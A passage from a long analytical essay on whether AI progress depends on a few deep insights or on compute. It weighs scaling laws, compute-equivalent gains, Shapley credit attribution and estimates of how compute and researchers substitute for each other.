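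*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) comes closest to measuring the whole field. It includes a method for calculating how unequally each year's citations are distributed among computer science papers, using the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches one when a single paper gets nearly all of them. For comparison, *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) gives an average of 0.58 for papers in the same journal, which is also what the common curve implies. But one year's citations go to papers of all ages, and older, heavily cited papers raise the coefficient. Hanson's test would require comparing machine-learning papers from a single year, including conference papers, with papers of the same age from other fields.

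### What a citation measures

Even if machine learning's citations were distributed as in other fields, its progress might still be unusually lumpy, because citations could follow the rank of an advance instead of its size. Hanson acknowledged this in a note he added on 24 March 2018. Suppose the three best ideas of the year bring gains of 100, 2 and 1.5 times in one field, and of 3, 2 and 1.5 times in another. If the best idea in each field gets 1,000 citations, the second 300 and the third 100, the two fields will have identical citation records.

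Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields. But the *Science* article he quoted gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. Papers with more citations are more likely to be cited again. If that tendency produces much of the citation curve, fields will look alike however different their advances are. It also enlarges small differences, so finding citations concentrated in a few papers wouldn't prove that the ideas differed greatly in size.

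Secrecy is a newer difficulty. When readers pointed out that companies keep their best work to themselves, Hanson answered that people who called recent progress lumpy were citing published results, so he could test those same results. That was a fair answer in 2018, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, training data or training method, and leading laboratories now keep much of what they learn private. It's hard to say which way this biases the count, because the laboratories may be hiding a few large ideas or thousands of small ones.

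On 27 March Hanson added that patents might be more directly relevant, and asked whether their value and citations are more unequal in AI than elsewhere. A patent's value is closer to what he wanted to measure than a paper's popularity is. But Google has patents on both dropout and the transformer, and researchers everywhere use these ideas freely, so the patents' earnings would badly understate the ideas' worth.

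### Small steps and a sudden jump

Hanson cared about lumpiness because he thought it was the main reason to expect one project to leap ahead. *Lumpiness* describes another way that could happen. AI might need many small improvements, most of which make little visible difference, until the last few push it over a threshold and suddenly make it much more capable. A reader of Hanson's post compared this to the first nuclear bomb, which took many improvements that each added nothing to the explosive yield by themselves before the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons.

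Arithmetic can produce something similar without any hidden trigger. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A program that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it finishes 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. A long series of small gains in reliability would turn a nearly useless program into a useful one, even though no single gain would belong on a list of insights.

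The threshold objection weakens Hanson's inference that many small innovations will produce gradual change. A leading team could jump ahead without a single deep idea if it crossed the threshold first, and its advantage would then depend on how long its rivals took to make the last few improvements. But the objection doesn't support the claim that AI needs only a few insights, because it applies equally well if AI needs thousands of small ones.

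## Whether "scaling works" is itself an insight

Since about 2020, the leading AI laboratories have acted on the idea that a simple neural network keeps improving if it is given more compute and data. Anyone listing the field's major insights has to decide whether to include this one. That decision determines whether the growth in compute that 1a3orn scored for Hanson counts as the consequence of a single short idea or as evidence that resources mattered more than ideas.

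### The case for counting it

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), states the idea in one sentence: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton drew the lesson from 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers would build human knowledge of a task into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that used far more computation overtook them. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, some entrants programmed in facts about words and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that used less knowledge of speech and much more computation.

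Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) goes further. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture they can apply uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern wrote the essay in response to GPT-3. The model had much the same design as its predecessor but was 117 times the size, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. He had been sceptical of such claims since 2004 and expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters.

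Gwern thought very few people held the strong view. In his account, Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, money and staff to build GPT-3 first, but didn't because they didn't believe it would work. DeepMind expected to need large networks, but also to have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time. OpenAI bet that it knew an important truth its richer rivals had missed. Five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Gwern knew of no other model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

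Acting on the idea of scaling changed what the rest of the field did. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, said that people used to tinker until something interesting happened, and then "the scaling insight arrived". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies all began doing the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported that by early 2026 the largest AI companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending.

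The claim that few people believed in scaling is only partly right. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a study from the Chinese company Baidu, already called it "widely believed" that larger training sets and models should improve accuracy. The rare belief was that the improvement would continue through a hundredfold increase and produce general abilities along the way. But by May 2022, as Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, critics who had once found GPT-3 absurdly wasteful were dismissing its results as obvious and mere engineering. Hindsight bias would produce the same reversal, so the fact that scaling seems obvious now shouldn't disqualify it as a deep insight.

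### The case against

A better reason for leaving it off is that it amounts to saying that new methods matter little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an internal document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he summarised its claim as being that all the cleverness, and all the demands for a new method, don't "matter very much". Hanson had been saying something similar about old methods and cheaper hardware. Yudkowsky's own example of a deep insight was Pearl's work on causality, from which a programmer can learn something about how to reason. A programmer who follows the advice to use more compute buys more chips and leaves the reasoning to the training process.

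Counting "scaling works" as an insight also makes the few-insights view impossible to refute. Progress from larger computers can then be credited to the insight of using them, just as progress from new designs is credited to the insights behind them. Because the view fits both outcomes, it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Hanson's supporters can stretch their position just as far. Amodei told Patel that he had seen little since 2017 that was out of line with his hypothesis, but the hypothesis includes seven factors. Four are compute, training time, and the quantity and quality of data, the last two of which resemble Hanson's content. The other three are methods that somebody had to think of: a training objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, and two techniques for keeping the arithmetic stable. If a believer files every useful new method under "things that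 help compute flow", no new method can count as evidence against Hanson's side either.

Sutskever also noticed that it is unclear what counts as scaling. Laboratories now spend heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, and he said he wouldn't even call that scaling. If somebody found a completely different way to train models, he asked, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

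Both camps can also find support in Sutton's essay. It recommends two general methods, search and learning, and treats nearly everything else as a distraction, which resembles Yudkowsky's view. It also holds that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which resembles Hanson's view of content. But Sutton wanted machines to learn the content, while Hanson had hopes for entering it by hand.

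"Scaling works" qualifies as an insight if an insight only has to be brief and reusable. It fails the Median Group's definition, which required an advance to let machines do more without using more resources. A reviewer can reasonably put it on a list, but shouldn't count it in Yudkowsky's favor. Under 1a3orn's test of surprise, someone who believed Hanson in 2008 would have been less surprised than someone who believed Yudkowsky to learn that this was the idea that mattered.

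### The regularity, the bet and the engineering

People use "scaling works" to mean a pattern in data, a decision to spend money based on that pattern, or the technical work that made the spending possible. These meanings support different answers to whether "scaling works" is an insight.

The pattern is best known from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, written mostly at OpenAI. They trained transformers ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along smooth power laws as they increased parameters, data or compute. For compute, spent in the best way, the formula is

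L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower ones.

This regularity mostly supports Hanson, since it describes steady returns to resources. Hestness and colleagues had found something similar in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, where better model designs lowered the error but didn't change how steeply it fell as the data grew. Still, whether a model's shape "hardly mattered" depends on the unit of measurement. On a curve this flat, making up a 3 per cent difference in loss takes about 1.8 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues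 were also mostly comparing transformers with other transformers, so the weak effect of shape can't show that the transformer itself was unimportant.

It is also hard to call the regularity *deep*. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They said they had no solid theoretical understanding of why the formulas held. Yudkowsky wanted insights into how intelligence works, whereas the formulas described a very reliable pattern that nobody could explain.

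Yudkowsky's side has its best evidence on the decision to spend. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, looked at what held back OpenAI's rivals. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3. They seemed to lack the insight that such models would be so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable. So a brief idea let OpenAI get ahead of larger organisations.

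That decision required more than knowing the curve, because a lower loss might not have given the models any abilities people wanted. Kaplan and colleagues listed this as an open question. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical blog post, describes the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that loss will keep falling, but denies that bigger models would be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Amodei, who helped write the scaling-law paper, told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he gave it about a 50 per cent chance of leading where he hoped. OpenAI took a real risk that turned out well, which is a different achievement from making a discovery.

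In a remark that Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that the ideas were all there, and eventually so were the data and the compute, but the missing ingredient was "conviction", because somebody had to believe that the combination would work. The remark is usually quoted in praise of the scaling hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis sound more like confidence in old ideas than a new one.

Even if the bet on scaling counts as an insight, it fits poorly with the scenario of a machine improving itself in a basement, because acting on it takes a great deal of money. OpenAI had to create a for-profit subsidiary to raise enough. OpenAI also couldn't keep the idea to itself once it had worked. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway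 to finding it.

The engineering work supports Hanson's view. When Hestness and colleagues tried to train their largest models on their largest datasets, their most common problem was running out of memory on their graphics chips, and some runs took six weeks. Splitting a model across several chips would have helped, but required substantial changes to the software. Larger models were also harder to train, and the team had to keep adjusting how many examples the network processed at once and how far each correction moved its parameters. None of these fixes would count as a deep insight, but more money could not have scaled the models without them. According to Rethink Priorities, though, the leading laboratories could all do this kind of work by 2020, so engineering better explains why scaling was possible by then than why OpenAI went first.

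### A gain of exactly one

Compute-equivalent gain measures only how much compute an idea saves in reaching the same performance, so the belief in scaling scores no gain. Suppose two teams use the same design, data and training procedure, but only one believes in scaling. Both need the same compute to reach a given loss, so the believers' gain is 1, meaning no saving, however much compute they later use.

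Suppose the believers then raise their budget from $100,000 to $10 million, which buys 100 times the compute, and adopt a method that makes training three times as efficient. Their effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, rises by a factor of 300. Because these gains multiply, a reviewer can divide the credit by taking logarithms. The method's share is log 3 / log 300, or about 19 per cent, and the extra compute gets the other 81 per cent. The belief gets no credit in this calculation because it multiplies effective compute by only 1, and log 1 is zero.

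Yet the team bought the extra compute because it believed that scaling works. If the reviewer credits the purchase to that belief, ideas account for the whole 300-fold rise instead of 19 per cent of it. Both figures are arithmetically correct. The lower one measures how much the ideas saved at a fixed level of performance, and the higher one measures how much of the rise would not have happened without them. A reviewer who switches between the two partway through can support whichever verdict they prefer.

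The zero applies to the belief that scaling works, not to everything in the scaling literature. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training a larger model and stopping early would reach the same loss as training a smaller one almost until it stopped improving, with 2.7 times the parameters but 65 per cent less compute, a gain of about 2.9. DeepMind's Chinchilla study later revised the advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, and the gain from that revision is also measurable. Both are ideas about *how* to scale, and they save compute in the ordinary way.

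The regularity can also save compute that compute-equivalent gain doesn't count, because that measure covers only the run that produces the model. If researchers can reliably predict from small models how large ones will behave, they can test designs on the small ones, as Hestness and colleagues recommended, and avoid large experiments that would have failed.

### How much later without it?

The belief can get some credit under a different measure, counterfactual delay, which is how much later the field would have reached the same point without the idea. An idea with a gain of 1 could have a delay of years if nobody else was willing to try it, while a trick that triples efficiency could have almost none if four laboratories find it in the same month.

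We can roughly compare an efficiency gain with a delay by converting the gain into time. If compute keeps doubling every six months, as it did from 2012 to 2020, a method that triples efficiency saves about nine and a half months of waiting for compute to grow. A belief counts for more than that if the field would have been two years behind without it. The conversion assumes that compute would have grown at the same rate without the belief, which is doubtful when the belief was one of the reasons it grew.

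The best evidence on delay is work that other people did at about the same time, and there is plenty of it for the regularity. Hestness and colleagues published power laws for data 25 months before Kaplan and colleagues' paper. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which predicts error from the size of both the model and the dataset, came out four months before it and cites several earlier studies that found power laws for data. Kaplan and colleagues added the law for compute and covered a much wider range of sizes. If they had never published, somebody would probably have found the rest within a year or two.

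The delay for the bet was probably longer, but harder to estimate. The Rethink Priorities researcher guessed that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. At a doubling every six months, that is a factor of two in compute, with an interval from about 1.1 to eight. The bet would be a minor contribution at the low end of that range and one of the more valuable ideas of the decade at the high end.

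Even that wide interval covers only how much two rivals gained from seeing GPT-3. If nobody had believed in scaling, the wait could have been much longer. It could also have been short, because chips were getting cheaper and people can run a cheap enough experiment without believing it will work. Gwern points out that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1998, from hardware trends alone, that affordable computers would rival a human brain in the 2020s. If hardware set the date, people who believed in scaling brought it forward only a little. But Moravec's prediction is weak evidence for this, because Gwern chose him afterwards as a forecaster who had done well.

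Papers published close together are also less independent than their dates make them look. The Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues cites a 2016 speech-recognition study as earlier evidence of power-law gains from data. The 2016 study's first author, Dario Amodei, later co-wrote the OpenAI paper, and another author, Gregory Diamos, also worked on the Baidu study. Counting the two later papers as separate discoveries would make the idea look easier to find than it was. Dates after May 2020 are even less useful for judging independence, because every laboratory that trained a huge language model already knew that OpenAI's had worked.

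## Why credit cannot be split cleanly between ideas and compute

Credit is easy to divide when an idea saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose a new method always matches the old one with a tenth of the compute, and the compute used also grows 10,000-fold. Getting the same result with the old method would take 100,000 times the original compute, or five factors of ten. The new method accounts for one of these and the extra compute for four. The split is the same whichever change a reviewer considers first, because the factors can be multiplied in either order.

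Credit cannot be split cleanly between an idea and compute if the idea's gain depends on how much compute people use, as is probably true of some of the most important ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Economists call two inputs complements when each raises the value of the other, and the credit each complement gets depends heavily on which one is counted first.

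### The same history in two orders

Suppose compute again grows 10,000-fold, but the old method needs 10 times as much compute to match the new one at the old scale and 1,000 times as much at the new scale. To match the new method at the new scale, the old method would need 10,000 × 1,000 times the original compute, an increase of seven orders of magnitude.

One reviewer counts the idea first. At the old scale, the idea adds one order of magnitude, and the growth in compute then adds six more. Another reviewer counts compute first. With the old method, 10,000 times as much compute adds four orders of magnitude, and switching to the new method then adds three more.

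| Order of calculation | Orders of magnitude credited to the idea | Orders of magnitude credited to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Idea first | 1 | 6 |
| Compute first | 3 | 4 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 5 |

One reviewer gives the idea 14 per cent of the credit and the other gives it 43 per cent, though they agree on every fact. Oddly, a supporter of Yudkowsky should want to count compute first, because the idea is then added at the scale where it is worth most.

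The reviewers actually disagree about only two of the seven orders of magnitude. The idea alone would have supplied one, and compute alone would have supplied four. The other two appear only when both change, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

A reviewer could try to divide the credit chronologically. If researchers adopted the method after compute had grown a hundredfold, and the method's advantage had reached 100 by then, it gets two orders of magnitude and compute gets five. This measures how much the method added on the day people adopted it, but it penalises foresight. Someone who found the method at the start would get one order of credit, while someone who found it at the end would get three.

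### What a Shapley average can justify

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than apart. Each member gets the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every sequence in which the group could have formed. In the example above, the idea gets the average of one and three, which is two, and compute gets the average of six and four, which is five. This splits the two disputed orders of magnitude equally.

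Splitting the joint part of a gain equally between ideas and compute has advantages. The shares always add up to the total, two factors that contribute equally get equal credit, and a factor that never adds anything gets none. It also stops reviewers from counting the factors in whichever order suits their side. But the equal split is a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that it is correct.

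The Shapley shares also don't show what would have happened without the idea or without the growth in compute. Without the idea, the field would have gained four orders of magnitude instead of seven, a loss of three. Without the growth in compute, it would have gained one, a loss of six. Three is therefore the right figure for how much the idea mattered in that sense, and one is the right figure for what it could have done on old hardware. The idea's Shapley share of two is the average of these figures and doesn't answer either question.

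The shares also depend on how finely the reviewer divides the contributors. Suppose the new method has two parts that are useless without each other, and the reviewer lists them separately. The two disputed orders now require three contributors, and each gets a third of the credit for them, so the total credit for ideas rises from 2 orders to about 2.3. With ten such parts it would rise to 2.8. The Median Group's list of insights had the same weakness, since splitting its entries unevenly could change the forecast.

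### Attribution in practice

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied Shapley values to pairs of well-known image-recognition models. It credited algorithms with between 25 and 70 per cent of the improvement in most cases, and compute with 30 to 55 per cent. Algorithms got 71 per cent of the credit for the progress from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25 per cent for the progress from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Because the split depends on which models are compared, a supporter of either Yudkowsky or Hanson could choose a pair that favours their side.

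Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the same approach on 231 language models. They first made a rough estimate, multiplying the gains from algorithms and compute. It suggested that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while compute itself grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, that gives compute 58 per cent of the credit. They then calculated Shapley values for the fall in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with loss. These gave scaling 60 to 95 per cent of the credit and algorithms 5 to 40 per cent, depending on which models they compared.

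These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they rest on an assumption that makes credit easier to split. In the version that Ho and colleagues preferred, algorithms improve at a steady rate each year and help equally at every scale. They needed Shapley values only because the formula connecting resources to perplexity is curved. They also tried versions in which the returns to scale could change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well, so the data couldn't show whether algorithms help equally at every scale.

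In a comparison between an LSTM from 2016 and a transformer from 2018, scaling got 79 per cent of the credit and algorithms got 21 per cent. But the formula included the models' dates and not their architectures, so it counted the switch to the transformer as two years of average progress. Ho and his co-authors separately estimated the transformer's gain at about sevenfold. They added that this could be too low if the transformer was also "a convenient vehicle through which to productively channel compute", which would make it a complement to compute.

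A more recent attempt has better data but a similar assumption. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

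The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, adjusted for guessing. The period effect captures techniques that everybody had by a given date, and the developer effect captures one company's "secret sauce". Each effect can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. For example, the effect for the latest period is 0.69, which equals the gain from multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

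Training compute rose about 5,000-fold and the log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. In the equation, compute contributes +2.9, which is more than the whole improvement, while shared techniques contribute +0.7, the developer +0.3 and features of the particular models −1.3. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

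The same equation gives the opposite result for small models. Mertens and his co-authors also compared the first model to score at least 15 per cent with the smallest later one to do so, which used a fiftieth of the compute. Compute contributed −1.4, while shared techniques and the developers' own techniques contributed +0.7 and +0.8. A reviewer will therefore credit compute when judging how good the best models have become, but ideas when judging how much less compute a given ability requires.

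The equation also treats every technique as multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. If a technique helps large models more, the extra benefit can appear in the regression as an effect of compute. The study tested for this by letting the compute coefficient vary between periods. The coefficient rose from 0.64 to 0.80, which wasn't a statistically significant change. This is only weak reassurance, because the standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a near doubling.

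The separate regressions for major developers show a clearer problem, with a coefficient of 1.10 among the smaller models and 0.47 among the larger ones. If 0.47 is right for the frontier, compute contributed about 1.7 of the 2.5-point rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, which would still be the largest share but leaves more room for ideas. OpenAI also hasn't published a compute figure for GPT-4.5, so the one used here is an outside estimate. Because nearly all the models in the sample are transformers, whatever the transformer did to make large amounts of compute useful appears in the results as a contribution of compute.

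### Finding ideas takes compute

Researchers find ideas by training models and comparing the results, so some of the credit for an idea may belong to the compute used to find it. The calculations so far have not accounted for this.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tries to measure how much compute it takes to develop new algorithms. Barnett, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, listed 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The amounts were often small. Training all the models for the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one eight-chip machine, less than a seven-thousandth of what it took to train GPT-3. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though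 testing some of them required many chips.

About half the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This seems to support Yudkowsky, because a modest laboratory could apparently have found many of the ideas in today's best models. But the compute used to develop new innovations, excluding those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year. The compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

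The totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so researchers used at least this much compute. They may have needed less, since people with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly. Barnett also counted innovations without weighting them by importance, so the half that would fit under the cap could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

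The most important omission is tests at larger scale, because a promising result on a small model may not hold on a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that training models on human feedback, or training them to reason at length, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers who came up with either idea on cheap hardware would still have needed expensive hardware to learn that it was good.

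### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

If researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by thinking harder and designing better experiments, ideas deserve more of the credit. If they can't, new ideas depend on the supply of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other.

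*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how much employers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute and a laboratory responds by using 2 per cent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions.

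Suppose a laboratory where compute and labour have equal weight gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute. In the standard formula that Whitfill and Wu used, its research effort rises about 30-fold if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2. If the elasticity is one half, the effort doesn't quite double, and even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it.

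Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers as 2.58 in one version of their model and −0.10 in the other. An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that the two are easy to substitute. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

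The versions differ in what they count as the compute input. One counts operations, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories responded by buying far more of them per employee, as one would expect if compute were replacing labour. The other version counts experiments near the size of the laboratory's largest models. Those models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Laboratories still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as if they couldn't do without the experiments.

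Both versions have some support. The data are better for the version that counts operations. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, and it changed the result completely. Counting full-size experiments also fits Paino's remark about innovations that fail at scale, though scaling laws can let researchers replace some large experiments with small ones.

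Neither number deserves much confidence. Both come from only 27 observations, and when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. This assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments a laboratory could run, and they warned that it could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong.

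*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A different ratio would change the elasticities only if it had varied over time, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu are two of this later paper's nine authors, and it calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". It proposes that laboratories ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

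The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* said only that experimental compute "could be a strong complement" to research labour and left a full account of compute's roles to future work.

### Methods that wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues also show how complementarity can mislead people who measure progress in algorithms. The usual approach assumes that

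capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers can observe capability and compute, so they divide one by the other and call the result algorithmic progress. As an extreme alternative, the paper considers

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms now help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them.

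If A is already 1,000 and T is 100, capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000, and improving the algorithms further does nothing. If compute then rises to 1,000, capability rises to a million. Someone using the usual approach would divide capability by compute, get 100 before and 1,000 after, and report a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though nobody had any new ideas. Someone else could just as easily make the reverse error and conclude that algorithms were unimportant because capability rose only when compute did. But with A stuck at 100, the same compute would have produced only a tenth of the capability.

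If the world resembles this second formula, a very clever AI on a fixed set of chips would soon stop improving. But Cunningham and colleagues also argue that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale *because* compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, nobody would have had a reason to look for such methods or a way to check that they worked. People might instead have found ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

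The reply is plausible, and the history of the transformer offers some support. Its designers wanted a network that could process all the words of a text in parallel, which suited the chips they had. But the reply is hard to test, because no leading laboratory has spent the past decade without growing compute. Even if it is right, it shows only that researchers would have looked for different methods, which might not have been as good. The observed dependence on compute is best read as stronger evidence about the ideas people pursued than about the ideas they could have had.

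Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that scale makes good ideas easier to notice. In the worked example above, the new method is worth 10 times the compute at the old scale and 1,000 times at the new one. If a careless researcher loses nine-tenths of that advantage through poor implementation, the method looks no better than the existing one at the old scale, and the researcher drops it. At the new scale it still looks 100 times better. The essay makes the same point about the transformer, which would outperform the LSTM at today's scale even if it were implemented very badly.

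More compute can partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue. People have long disagreed about whether they can recognise a deep insight when they see one, and the answer may depend on how large an experiment they can run. More compute also reduces how much later a discovery would have come if its discoverers had missed it. If nobody had thought of the transformer in 2017, each later increase in compute would have made it harder to miss.

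Forethought suggests that growing compute also makes new groups of ideas worth having. But the argument assumes that someone tries the idea, and a large advantage doesn't help a method that nobody has thought of. It applies best to ideas that many people have had and abandoned after disappointing tests.

Ideas can also deserve some of the credit for compute. Cunningham and colleagues' model includes a loop in which more capable AI brings in money that pays for more chips. The four orders of magnitude that compute supplies by itself in the worked example could therefore be partly the result of earlier ideas that made AI worth investing in. A reviewer who credits compute for helping people find ideas should account for this effect too, but nobody has yet measured both.

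## How the gain from one idea is measured

AI researchers report improvements in units that don't convert into one another. One technique might raise the share of mathematics problems a model solves by ten percentage points while another lowers its loss by 2 per cent, and those figures don't show which improvement was larger. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed expressing each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. They chose compute because more of it improves most of a model's abilities fairly predictably.

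Davidson and his co-authors studied ways to improve a finished model, such as connecting it to a web browser or fine-tuning it (training it a little more on selected examples). Researchers have since applied the measure to architectures and training methods too.

### Running the comparison

A researcher chooses a compute budget, a measure of performance and an older method to use as the reference. The researcher trains one model with each method on that budget, then works out how much compute the old method would need to match the new one's performance. The gain is that amount divided by the original budget. It is often simpler to fix a performance target and compare the compute each method needs to reach it. If the old method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10²¹ operations and the new one does so with 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 10²¹ / (2.5 × 10²⁰), or 4.

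The hard part is treating both methods equally. Each should have its own best settings and the mix of model size and data that suits its compute budget. If the researcher tunes the new method carefully but leaves the old one with settings that double its compute needs, a fourfold gain will look eightfold. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM with the transformer, they tuned the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) for both designs. They gave the LSTM one layer after finding that this worked better than two. To measure smaller changes, they used ablations, altering one component at a time and recording how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

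Few published comparisons are this careful. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the results they collected often gave only a minimum for the gain. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model picked the most promising one. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered directly. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

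Another case required interpolation. A model with about 200 times the compute of another scored 72 per cent on a maths test, compared with 52 per cent, while a better way of training the model that picks solutions added 8 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, those 8 points are equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. This estimate depends on that assumption because the calculation used only two levels of compute.

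### Parallel lines and diverging lines

On a graph of loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales, each step to the right means ten times as much compute. Each method appears as a line sloping down to the right, and the gain of one method over another is the horizontal distance between their lines. If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same everywhere, so one measurement is enough. A method worth 4 times the compute in a small experiment is also worth 4 times in the largest training run.

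If the new method's line is steeper, its distance from the old method's line grows with compute. Suppose loss falls in proportion to C^−0.10 with the old method and C^−0.125 with the new one, where C is training compute. The gain then grows as C^0.2, because 1 − 0.10/0.125 is 0.2. If the gain is 4 when the old method uses 10²¹ operations, it is 40 when the old method uses 10²⁶.

Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. The new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old one does with C. In their experiments, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. Extending the fitted lines to the compute in use in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. The two smaller figures come from models they trained, but the 77 is an extrapolation, and a trend fitted to small models may not hold at larger sizes.

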